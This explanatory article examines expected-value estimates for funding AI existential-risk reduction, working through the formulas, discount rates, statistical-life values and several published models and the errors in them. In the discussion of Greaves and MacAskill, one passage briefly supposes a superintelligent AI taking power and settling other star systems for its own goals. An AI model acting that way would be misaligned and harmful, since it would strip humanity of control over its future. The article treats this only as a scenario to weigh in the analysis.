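# Expected-value estimates for reducing AI existential risk, and the case against taking them literally

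## What these estimates are and who uses them

An expected-value estimate for AI existential risk is a calculation of how much good a sum of money or a person's work does by making an AI-caused catastrophe less likely. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, though many of the calculations count only extinction. Most people who make these estimates belong to effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to find where money or effort does the most good. They use the estimates to compare AI safety work (research and policy meant to prevent such a catastrophe) with other things a donor could fund, such as malaria nets. AI safety often scores far higher, and people in the movement disagree about how much anyone should act on that result.

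One simple estimate needs only four guesses about the AI safety field as a whole. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an essay that went unpublished for some years, gives a range for each: the field has so far lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, it has 300 to 10,000 people, each person costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and the average career in the field has lasted three to seven years.

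With round numbers from near the middle of those ranges, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If their work has lowered the probability of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500, then with about 8 billion people alive it has saved 16 million lives "in expectation", at about $60 each. The averages in *Our Top Charities*, a list from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow, range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. On these guesses, AI safety is more than fifty times as cost-effective, even without counting future generations.

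### The formula and its units

An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let V be the value of the future if no catastrophe happens, L the value lost if one does, and p the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p) × V + p × (V − L) = V − pL.

A grant of C dollars that lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁ raises this by (p₀ − p₁) × L. V has dropped out, so nobody needs to know how good the future will be in total, only how much of it a catastrophe would destroy. Dividing by the cost gives the formula behind nearly all the published figures:

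value per dollar = (p₀ − p₁)/C × L,

or, in words, the fall in the probability of catastrophe per dollar, times the value lost if the catastrophe happens. In the example, a fall of 0.002 for $1 billion, times 8 billion lives, comes to 0.016 lives per dollar.

"16 million lives in expectation" is a probability-weighted average of two outcomes, neither of which is 16 million lives saved. On the example's assumptions, the billion dollars has a 1 in 500 chance of saving everybody and a 499 in 500 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

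The probabilities here are credences, or degrees of belief. Nobody can estimate them from past cases, because humanity has not yet gone extinct. Estimators often calculate the reduction in risk by multiplying two credences, one for the size of the risk and one for the share of it that the work removes. If the risk is 10% and the field removes one fiftieth of it, the reduction is the same 0.2 percentage points as before. Loose wording can cause large errors here, because "lowers the risk by 2%" could mean either one fiftieth of the risk or two percentage points, and in this case the second is ten times the first.

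These reductions in risk are small, so people measure them in small units. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and here it always means an absolute reduction of that size in the probability of existential catastrophe. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, averting one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and averting one microdoom saves 8,000. The 0.2 percentage points in the example are 20 basis points, which cost the field $50 million each.

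That $50 million is an average, the field's total spending divided by everything it is supposed to have achieved. A donor deciding what to fund next needs the marginal figure, the effect of the next dollar or person, which can be very different. If the first few hundred researchers took up the most promising problems, the next recruit will probably achieve less than the average. The next recruit might achieve more than the average if the field has only recently worked out what to do. NunoSempere used judgement to get from the average to the marginal figure, arguing that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, selects strongly for talent and so probably does at least as well per dollar as the field as a whole. That may be right, but it adds a fifth guess to the previous four.

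### Multiplying rough guesses

Calculations of this kind are called Fermi estimates, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The estimator breaks an unknown quantity into factors, makes a rough guess at each, and multiplies the guesses. The result is often closer than one might expect, because some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. But the errors also multiply, so if three factors are each twice too high, the product is eight times too high. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in its blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that the typical estimate of this sort "involves geometrically combining multiple unreliable figures".

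In NunoSempere's ranges, the top value is 200 times the bottom for risk reduction, about 33 times for the number of people, and a little over twice for both cost and career length. A basis point would have cost about $315,000 if all four values were at the favourable ends of their ranges, and $10.5 billion, about 33,000 times as much, if all four were at the unfavourable ends.

Independent guesses rarely all miss the same way, so the likely error is smaller than that. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Measured in powers of ten, the four ranges are 2.30, 1.52, 0.33 and 0.37 wide. If each is the same confidence interval of a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the width of the result is

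√(2.30² + 1.52² + 0.33² + 0.37²) ≈ 2.8 powers of ten,

or a factor of about 640. NunoSempere reported a cost per basis point of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, a factor of about 700, which is close. Two thirds of the squared width comes from a single input, the amount of risk the field has removed. Better data on salaries would hardly narrow the answer at all.

Counting only people now alive, the reported cost per life saved ranges from about $2 to about $1,600. Even the high end is below GiveWell's $3,500, but this comparison is reliable only if the ranges assumed for the inputs are wide enough, and those ranges are also guesses. If all four inputs take their worst values together, saving a life costs about $13,000, well above GiveWell's figure. The field may also have made a catastrophe more likely, which a product of positive numbers cannot represent. NunoSempere takes that possibility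 seriously but models only the positive part of the field's effect.

### Who makes the estimates, and why

GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve lives at the lowest cost. Its top charities provide bed nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and vaccination incentives, and many high-quality studies support most of these programmes. People usually compare estimates for AI safety with GiveWell's cost per life saved.

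According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has funded AI safety since 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so older estimates use the old name.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, specialised in small, early-stage grants and in its last years gave mostly to work on AI risk. Its managers have since closed it, and one of them noted in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, among other things, that many more grantmakers now work in AI safety than when the fund began. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, much of the old fund's remit has passed to a successor that typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Rethink Priorities, a research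 organisation, goes furthest in explicit modelling. It built a software tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, to compare projects of very different kinds. In 2026 it launched a fund that uses a later model to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

Most of the figures come from individuals writing on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. NunoSempere's list of earlier estimates of what a basis point is worth consisted largely of forum answers, an unpublished document, and a remark in a podcast interview. Some of the people quoted there work in the field and have thought about the question for years. Hardly any of the numbers have been peer reviewed, and several are openly based on gut feeling.

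Funders guess because nobody can directly measure how much a grant reduces extinction risk. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then counting deaths. NunoSempere points out that testing a grant's effect on extinction this way would require several copies of the world, with the grant funded in only some of them. A funder can instead measure intermediate results, for instance by comparing what applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship went on to do with what those who narrowly missed did. Few organisations have tried this, and most projects are too small or too unusual to yield a usable sample. Even with good data on intermediate results, a funder would still have to decide how many research papers are worth one law, and for that it would again need a common unit, something like basis points.

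A funder compares grants whenever it approves one and turns down another. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the aim as equalising marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does roughly the same good in any of its funds. If a dollar would do more good in one fund, money should move there until it no longer does. Taken strictly, this rule requires an estimate of good done per dollar for every fund, including those that try to prevent events that have never happened. In practice, Coefficient Giving does not apply it so strictly. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) called formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" where the goal is as hard to measure as a fall in catastrophic risk, though it added that even rough estimates sharpen its view of the trade-offs.

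Rethink Priorities argues more forcefully for explicit models. Someone who allocates money across causes without a model still relies on moral weights, attitudes to risk and guesses about effectiveness, but keeps them in their head, where other people cannot inspect them and they may be inconsistent. With a written model, two people who disagree can find the input they disagree about and see how much it changes the answer. This is a strong argument for writing the calculation down, but a much weaker one for ranking grants by the result, which is what the dispute is mainly about.

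### Taking an estimate literally

Taking an estimate literally means treating the formula's output as an option's expected value and ranking options by it. Karnofsky reconstructs the reasoning in his post. A donor calculates that a dollar spent on some programme does an amount of good V. The donor admits V is very rough but says it is unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high, and concludes that V is the expected value. If the charity running the programme might waste three quarters of the money, the donor multiplies V by a quarter and uses the result in the same way.

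One of his examples comes from global health. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities, defended a charity called Deworm the World. It spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes and the rest on advocacy and other work that was harder to assess. Crouch assumed for the sake of argument that all the rest was wasted. This raised the published cost of deworming from $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (roughly, a year of healthy life) to $3.40/0.74, or about $4.60. That still compared well with the alternatives, and he thought the charity worth recommending. His adjustment accounts for the risk of waste, but not for possible error in the $3.40 estimate itself.

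The same habit has odder results when one option is well understood and the other is a wild guess. Suppose you are certain you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and you also guess, on almost no evidence, that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, these numbers favour the research. Karnofsky had also met many people who argued that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

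Some readers thought he was attacking expected value itself. He replied that he accepted the ideal and tried to do as much expected good as he could with his own giving. He described himself as risk-neutral, meaning that he valued a gamble at exactly its expected value. He firmly rejected taking an estimate literally when nobody had adjusted it towards a prior, the distribution one would assign to an option's value before seeing the estimate. He also held, with less confidence, that a calculation involving a lot of guesswork should not be taken literally even after a formal adjustment, because he doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment well by formula. He had looked at many published estimates of the value of aid programmes and had never found one with such an adjustment. He agreed that some calculations are precise enough to use as they stand.

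Karnofsky was objecting only to the "any imaginable probability" argument, not to work on existential risk. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, seemed to reject that argument too. At the time, GiveWell ranked charities that reduce catastrophic risks below aid to poor countries on its list of things to investigate, but still fairly high, and Karnofsky had recently begun looking into them himself.

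## How the value of preventing extinction is calculated

L, the value lost if the catastrophe happens, varies more between estimates than any other term in the formula, mostly because people disagree about whom to count. It is about 8 billion lives if only people now alive count, and can be more than 100 trillion times as large if everyone who might ever live counts.

### People alive today

Averting one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. Saving that many people with malaria nets, at $5,000 per life, would cost $4 billion. A donor who counts only present people should therefore pay up to $4 billion to avert a basis point, and buy nets instead if it costs more.

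The $5,000 is the cost of saving a life by a cheap and well-tested method, not an estimate of what a life is worth. If nets cost twice as much, a basis point would be worth $8 billion to this donor, even though the value of a life would not have changed.

Even this simple calculation involves moral choices. It treats the death of 8 billion people as twice as bad as the death of 4 billion, although some people think losing everyone would be far worse than that. It gives every death the same weight, although malaria nets mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person. It also assumes the work protects people alive now, but a project that takes twenty years to produce results will come too late for some of them.

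### What people pay for their own safety

Governments put a much higher figure on a life. Economists estimate it from how much people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. If the average person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size. It is 2,000 times the donor's $5,000 because it measures what Americans would give up for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what a charity needs to spend to save a life in a poor country.

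A basis point of extinction risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies. At $10 million per life, averting that risk is worth $1,000 per American, or $330 billion for all 330 million Americans. This figure excludes people in other countries and future generations.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that the US government could take for less than $400 billion over ten years. Up to $10 billion of that would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to biosecurity. They assume that together these measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

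With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, and get $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in catastrophe risk. With that estimate, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

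The paper's figure of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a judgement. To support it, the paper asks readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claims that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The paper calls that a low bar, and it may well be. But a government's test for funding the package is also easier to pass than a donor's. A cut of 0.1 points would save 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, and a cut of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. A donor who counted only present lives would still do better to fund bed nets than the whole package, though parts of the package may be much cheaper per life saved.

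The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks the same kind of question about AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year, without accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

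His model makes that allowance. A representative person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a ten-year period, and its probability δ(x) falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming c, V is the value of life after the period and β is a discount factor. At the best choice, the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, s, satisfies

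s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. Jones values a remaining life at $10 million and annual consumption at $56,000, so v is about 180. With η = 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so he concludes that spending about that share of GDP could be optimal.

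For his main result, he assumes an extinction risk of 1%, half of which no amount of money can remove, and supposes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also draws the inputs at random 10 million times. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across these draws, and is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third. These figures give no weight to future generations. When he adds one generation as large as the present population, the spending in the main result rises to 29.5% of GDP.

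These shares look too high for his own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk by 33 basis points, which are worth $33,000 at $1,000 per basis point. The formula seems to mix units. A period in the model lasts ten years, but 180 is the ratio of the value of a life to one year's consumption. The ratio to ten years' consumption is 18. With 18 in the formula, his main assumptions would justify no spending at all, because removing even the first basis point of risk would cost each person over $2,000.

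That would not justify spending nothing in reality, since Jones had no data on how well such spending works and tried a wide range of values. On Shulman and Thornley's more cautious guess, reducing the risk by one basis point would cost $40 billion, or about $120 per American, which is clearly worth the money. A government can use the value of a statistical life to estimate roughly what that reduction is worth to its citizens, but it also needs to know what the reduction costs, which neither paper measured.

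### Future people at a discount

Some donors want to count later generations without giving them full weight. Suppose the population stays at N, a year of life is worth X dollars, and each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before. The value of the whole future is then

N × X × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …) = N × X / d,

and a basis point is worth 0.0001 times that. In a 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant worked this out for three sets of inputs:

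| Population (N) | Payment per life-year (X) | Discount rate (d) | Value of one basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | $100 trillion |

The last figure is about 1,400 times the first. The discount rate, which is the only input that changes between the second and third rows, accounts for a factor of 500. Population and payment together account for a factor of less than three.

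Dividing by d is the same as multiplying by 1/d years. At 5%, the entire future counts as much as 20 years at full value, which is much less than one lifetime. At 3% it counts as much as 33 years, and at 0.01% as much as 10,000. At a 3% rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today, and one five centuries from now counts for about one four-millionth.

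The $5,000 used for X in the first row is the value of one year of life rather than a whole life, because the formula counts each person again in every year they live. A charity that saves a small child for $5,000 buys perhaps 60 years of life, at about $80 a year. With X at $80, the first row would come to $1.1 billion. This is less than the $4 billion calculated earlier for people now alive, because that calculation did not discount anyone's later years.

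People choose a discount rate for different reasons. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies use rates between 2% and 7% because money has other uses and people prefer benefits sooner. A donor might discount because they care less about distant generations, or because they expect some unavoidable risk of catastrophe in every future year, which limits the value of averting this one even if they care about all generations equally. The forum participant used 0.01% for the third row because, speaking as a planner for the whole world, they would hardly discount at all.

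Shulman and Thornley would instead let present citizens decide how much future generations count in public policy. They propose that governments include what people are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save few of the people now alive, so it has almost no value in a calculation that counts only them.

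### Future people at full weight

As d approaches zero, N × X / d grows without limit, so anyone who refuses to discount has to estimate how long humanity will last and how many people will live in that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 he added that even an extremely small cut in extinction risk would have a very high expected value. Greaves and MacAskill built on this work in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) to defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

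Their smallest population figure comes from comparing humans with other mammals. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a mammal species might, it has 10⁴ centuries ahead of it. With about 10 billion lives per century, that makes 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ future lives. The larger figures come from the same multiplication, with inputs that Greaves and MacAskill take from a researcher named Newberry:

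| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Digital minds are conscious computer programs, which could live in more places than humans and sustain more conscious life with the same energy. The Solar System scenarios allow large populations because a civilisation there could use over two billion times as much solar power as we can now. The 10¹¹ centuries given for the Milky Way equal ten trillion years, roughly the time until the era of stars ends.

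The largest scenario dominates the expected number of lives. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so it hardly matters how one divides the remaining 99.99% among the smaller scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate and believe that any reasonable figure must be at least that high. A credence of one in 1,000 in the biological Solar System scenario is enough to reach 10²⁴. Because some readers will distrust a result that depends on small credences in space settlement, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ figure assumes zero credence in space settlement or digital minds.

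For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid at least 1% of these catastrophes. The absolute reduction in risk is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or a tenth of a basis point. A billion dollars is 10 million times $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the equivalent of a trillion lives saved per $100 on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the lowest. Malaria nets, at about $4,000 per life, save 0.025 lives per $100.

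If one counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 0.008 lives per $100, or one life for $12,500, and nets are about three times as cost-effective. AI safety becomes more cost-effective than nets once more than 25 billion lives are at stake, or about two and a half centuries of people at 10 billion per century. So on these inputs, a donor has to count some people who are not yet born to prefer AI safety, but does not have to believe in galactic civilisations.

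Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose low inputs. They report that expert judgement tends to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, AI safety spending would save the life of someone alive today for $250, making it more cost-effective than bed nets even if future people are not counted. How much the case for AI safety relies on counting future people therefore depends on how large one thinks the risk is and how much of it money can remove.

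Their AI calculation also uses "lives saved" in a loose sense. They point out that a superintelligent AI that took power might settle other star systems in pursuit of its own goals, perhaps with a vast workforce of AIs whose welfare would matter morally. A dictator who used AI to entrench his rule might want many human followers. In such futures the population could be huge, and the loss would be how badly life went for those who existed.

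### Who rejects the moral premises

Counting people a million years from now at full weight requires accepting that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens," as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Anyone who discounts later lives merely because they are later rejects this premise, but someone who discounts them because they may never exist can accept it, since that discount is based on probability.

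The astronomical figures also depend on counting each happy life that never begins as a loss and adding up those losses across people. People who hold person-affecting views reject this, since they think we have reason to make people's lives go well but no reason to create people because their lives would go well. The forum post *Paper summary*, discussing Greaves and MacAskill's argument, notes that the absence of future lives would then not be such a loss, and extinction would not be so bad. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, so the objection doesn't affect the figure of 800,000 lives per basis point. It also has less force against the AI scenarios in which many people or digital minds exist whatever happens, because at least some person-affecting views give weight to how well they live.

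Total utilitarians can also reject the result if they are pessimistic about the future. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will, on average, be clearly worth living. If one expects more misery than happiness, additional lives lower the expected total, and early extinction could be the lesser evil. Some longtermists do not go that far but still care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist.

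Surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite suggest that many people have no settled view on how bad extinction would be. Only 23% of respondents said yes when asked whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes humanity out. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The answers may have changed because people had thought about it more, or because the new wording suggested an answer.

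Shulman and Thornley leave the premise out of their case for government spending, partly because so many people reject it and partly because it would justify too much sacrifice. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that no democratic government could sustain such a policy. This is a reason not to base public policy on the premise, but a private donor who accepts the premise can still act on it.

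## How much risk a grant or a career is said to remove

The other half of the formula, the fall in risk per dollar, rests mostly on guesses about how much AI safety work achieves. Estimates are either top-down or bottom-up. A top-down estimate divides the total risk removed by the AI safety field by the number of people or dollars in it. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the chances of everything that has to go right for one project to reduce risk, for instance that researchers solve a problem, that nobody else would have solved it, and that AI companies adopt the solution.

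NunoSempere prefers the top-down method because the effect of a whole field is large enough to have intuitions about. Estimating a single researcher's effect directly would require multiplying the chance that their line of research makes sense by the chance that it averts a catastrophe nobody else would have averted, and the result would be too small to picture.

### Sharing out the field's effect

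A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum used three small models to estimate how many microdooms one more career in AI safety averts. Its author called the models extremely naive and assumed the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

In one model, an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and returns diminish logarithmically on the way there. This curve for the total reduction R from n people reproduces the post's answer:

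R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000).

With 350 people in the field, one more adds

0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496,

or just under 50 microdooms (the post gives 49). At 8,000 present lives per microdoom, a single career saves almost 400,000 people in expectation.

On this curve, every doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 50,000 to 100,000. The first 350 people would therefore have already removed 10.2 points. NunoSempere, whose range for what the field has achieved goes up to only 2 points, thought even 5 was definitely too high.

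The estimate depends little on the field's ideal size, though that sounds like the most speculative input. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the estimate only from 50 microdooms to 35. The field's current size matters much more, because doubling it halves the estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. With 1,100 people in the formula, the next career averts 16 microdooms, less than a third of the original figure.

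Another model in the post allows for differences between people. It assumes that the existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that the best 10% of them account for 90% of that reduction. Those 35 people would avert about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 about 32 each. The post reports a mean of 286 microdooms per person, a median of 31 and a 90th percentile of 269. Someone who has no idea how good they will be at the work could reasonably use the mean, since they might turn out to be among the 35.

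The mean is 10% divided by 350, or 286 microdooms per person, however unequal people's contributions are. It is also an average for people already in the field. Under the logarithmic model, the first 350 people remove almost the same total, an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next person removes 50. In that model, the average is always ln(n) times the marginal effect, or nearly six times for a field of 350.

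In the third model, risk would fall linearly by 10 percentage points as the number of people grew from 350 to 10,000, so each of the 9,650 recruits averts about 10 microdooms. The table shows the results of all three models with the 2025 headcount and the other assumptions unchanged.

| Model | Microdooms per person, field of 350 | Microdooms per person, field of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, next person | 50 | 16 |
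| 10 points shared among current staff, average | 286 | 91 |
| Straight line to 10,000 people, next person | 10 | 11 |

The straight-line figure goes up because the same 10 points are now divided among fewer recruits. The increase makes little sense if the 750 people who joined in the meantime achieved anything.

The author concluded that an additional professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. This holds for the post's inputs, but in all of them the field can remove, or has already removed, 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. If the ideal workforce could remove only one point, an additional professional would avert 2.5 microdooms in a field of 350 people and 0.8 in a field of 1,100 under the logarithmic model.

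Readers of a similar career estimate disagreed about whether returns diminish this way. One suggested that each doubling of the total quality-adjusted effort so far might remove perhaps 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. If the risk is 20%, that is one or two percentage points per doubling, close to the 1.2 in the logarithmic model. Another replied that nobody can write down a realistic curve for research talent. A brilliant researcher might get nowhere alone, while an organisation full of such people might succeed, so returns would rise for a while before they fell. Nobody has measured either pattern, and the logarithm is a convenient compromise between constant returns and returns that stop abruptly.

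### Why one model gives both $27 million and $94 billion

NunoSempere's estimate for technical safety research also works from the top down, using the four ranges given earlier. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the cost per basis point. The median is $26.7 million and the mean is $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times as much. NunoSempere also reports the inverse, basis points per million dollars, which has a mean of 0.1358. This suggests a cost of $7.4 million per basis point (1 ÷ 0.1358 ≈ 7.4).

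These figures come from the same inputs, and the arithmetic is correct. Suppose that $100 million will remove either 10 basis points of risk or 0.001, with equal probability. A basis point then costs either $10 million or $100 billion, and the average of those two costs is about $50 billion. But a donor who spends the $100 million can expect to remove about 5 basis points, at $20 million each. Averaging the costs gives enormous weight to the case where the money does almost nothing, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. The median doesn't have this problem, because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the results but leaves the same one in the middle.

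The gap between the mean and median costs depends on the shape of the distributions. If all the inputs were log-normal, the mean would be 3.6 times the median, just as the median is 3.6 times the $7.4 million. The mean would then be about $97 million, a thousandth of the reported mean cost. The rest of the gap comes from the distribution for the risk removed by the field. NunoSempere recommends a beta distribution for quantities that must lie between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 0.01% and 2%, combined with log-normals for the other three inputs, reproduces the reported mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars.

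Near zero, the density of this beta distribution is proportional to x^(a − 1), with a about 0.7. The average of 1/x therefore involves the integral of x^(a − 2), which diverges at zero unless a is greater than 1. So the model's true mean cost is infinite. The $93.8 billion figure comes from the few most extreme draws, and another run could easily give a very different number.

For a donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation, $7.4 million is the right figure, because it comes from averaging the risk removed per dollar. It is also the figure that depends most on optimistic draws. The mean risk removed per dollar is 3.6 times the median, and the difference comes from draws in which a small, cheap field has removed one or two percentage points of risk. NunoSempere chose 2% as a "reasonable upper bound" by judgement.

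SoGive, the charity-research organisation that commissioned the work, suspected that the field had removed more risk than this, with fewer people and shorter careers. All three would lower the cost of removing a basis point of risk. SoGive also thought that each person might cost more, which would raise it.

These are all average costs. On the logarithmic curve, the next person to join a field of 300 to 10,000 people achieves between a sixth and a ninth as much as the average person in it, which would raise the $7.4 million figure to about $50 million. NunoSempere's favourable view of MATS, the training programme mentioned earlier, is a reason to adjust the cost down instead.

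### Multiplying chances along one project's path

In Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, a user estimates how likely a project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much of the risk a success would remove. The program then simulates the project 150,000 times. In most runs the project has no effect, in some it lowers the risk, and in a few it raises the risk.

One of the ready-made examples is a very large AI alignment project costing $8 billion to $20 billion. One user listed its default settings as a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The expected effect is then

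0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6% of what a success would achieve.

Some readers thought this was far too pessimistic for so much money. Rethink Priorities replied that alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or so easy that someone would solve it without the extra billions. It added that even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, getting companies and governments to adopt the solution looks extremely difficult. It also conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so it was plausible that the money had a higher chance of having some effect, but a lower chance of that effect being good.

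NunoSempere's essay understates this project's cost per basis point of existential risk removed by a factor of about 83. It repeats the project's cost of $8 billion to $20 billion and a commenter's calculation that the defaults lower existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, then converts these to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is about $133 million to $333 million per basis point. At $1.6 million per basis point, $8 billion would remove 50 percentage points of risk.

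The corrected figures hold only if 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points. It may instead mean 0.6% of the existing risk, since Rethink Priorities measures a project by the proportion of the yearly risk it removes. If the risk is 10%, the project would then remove 6 basis points, at a cost of $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point. The commenter put the chance of success at 3%, so a successful project would have to remove about 20 percentage points of risk on the first reading, or about a fifth of the existing risk on the second. The second seems the more natural assumption for a single project, but the discussion does not make clear which was meant.

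Rethink Priorities had hoped to supply defaults based on the best evidence and expert opinion, but its own contributors could not agree on them. It told users to put very little trust in the defaults it published.

A companion analysis for the same series compared twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. Its author considered nine at least possible, and these would remove between 0.2 and 7.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion. She called the other three, which would remove 55 to 567, implausible. NunoSempere's mean, converted to the same unit, is 136.

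The next table lists these estimates with Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low one. For the logarithmic model, it assumes a 20-year career at $100,000 a year.

| Estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, low inputs | 0.1 |
| Rethink Priorities' large project, 0.6% of a 10% risk | 0.3 to 0.75 |
| Companion analysis, nine possible projects | 0.2 to 7.2 |
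| Rethink Priorities' large project, 0.6 percentage points | 3 to 7.5 |
| NunoSempere, median | 37 |
| Logarithmic model, field of 1,100 | 79 |
| NunoSempere, mean | 136 |

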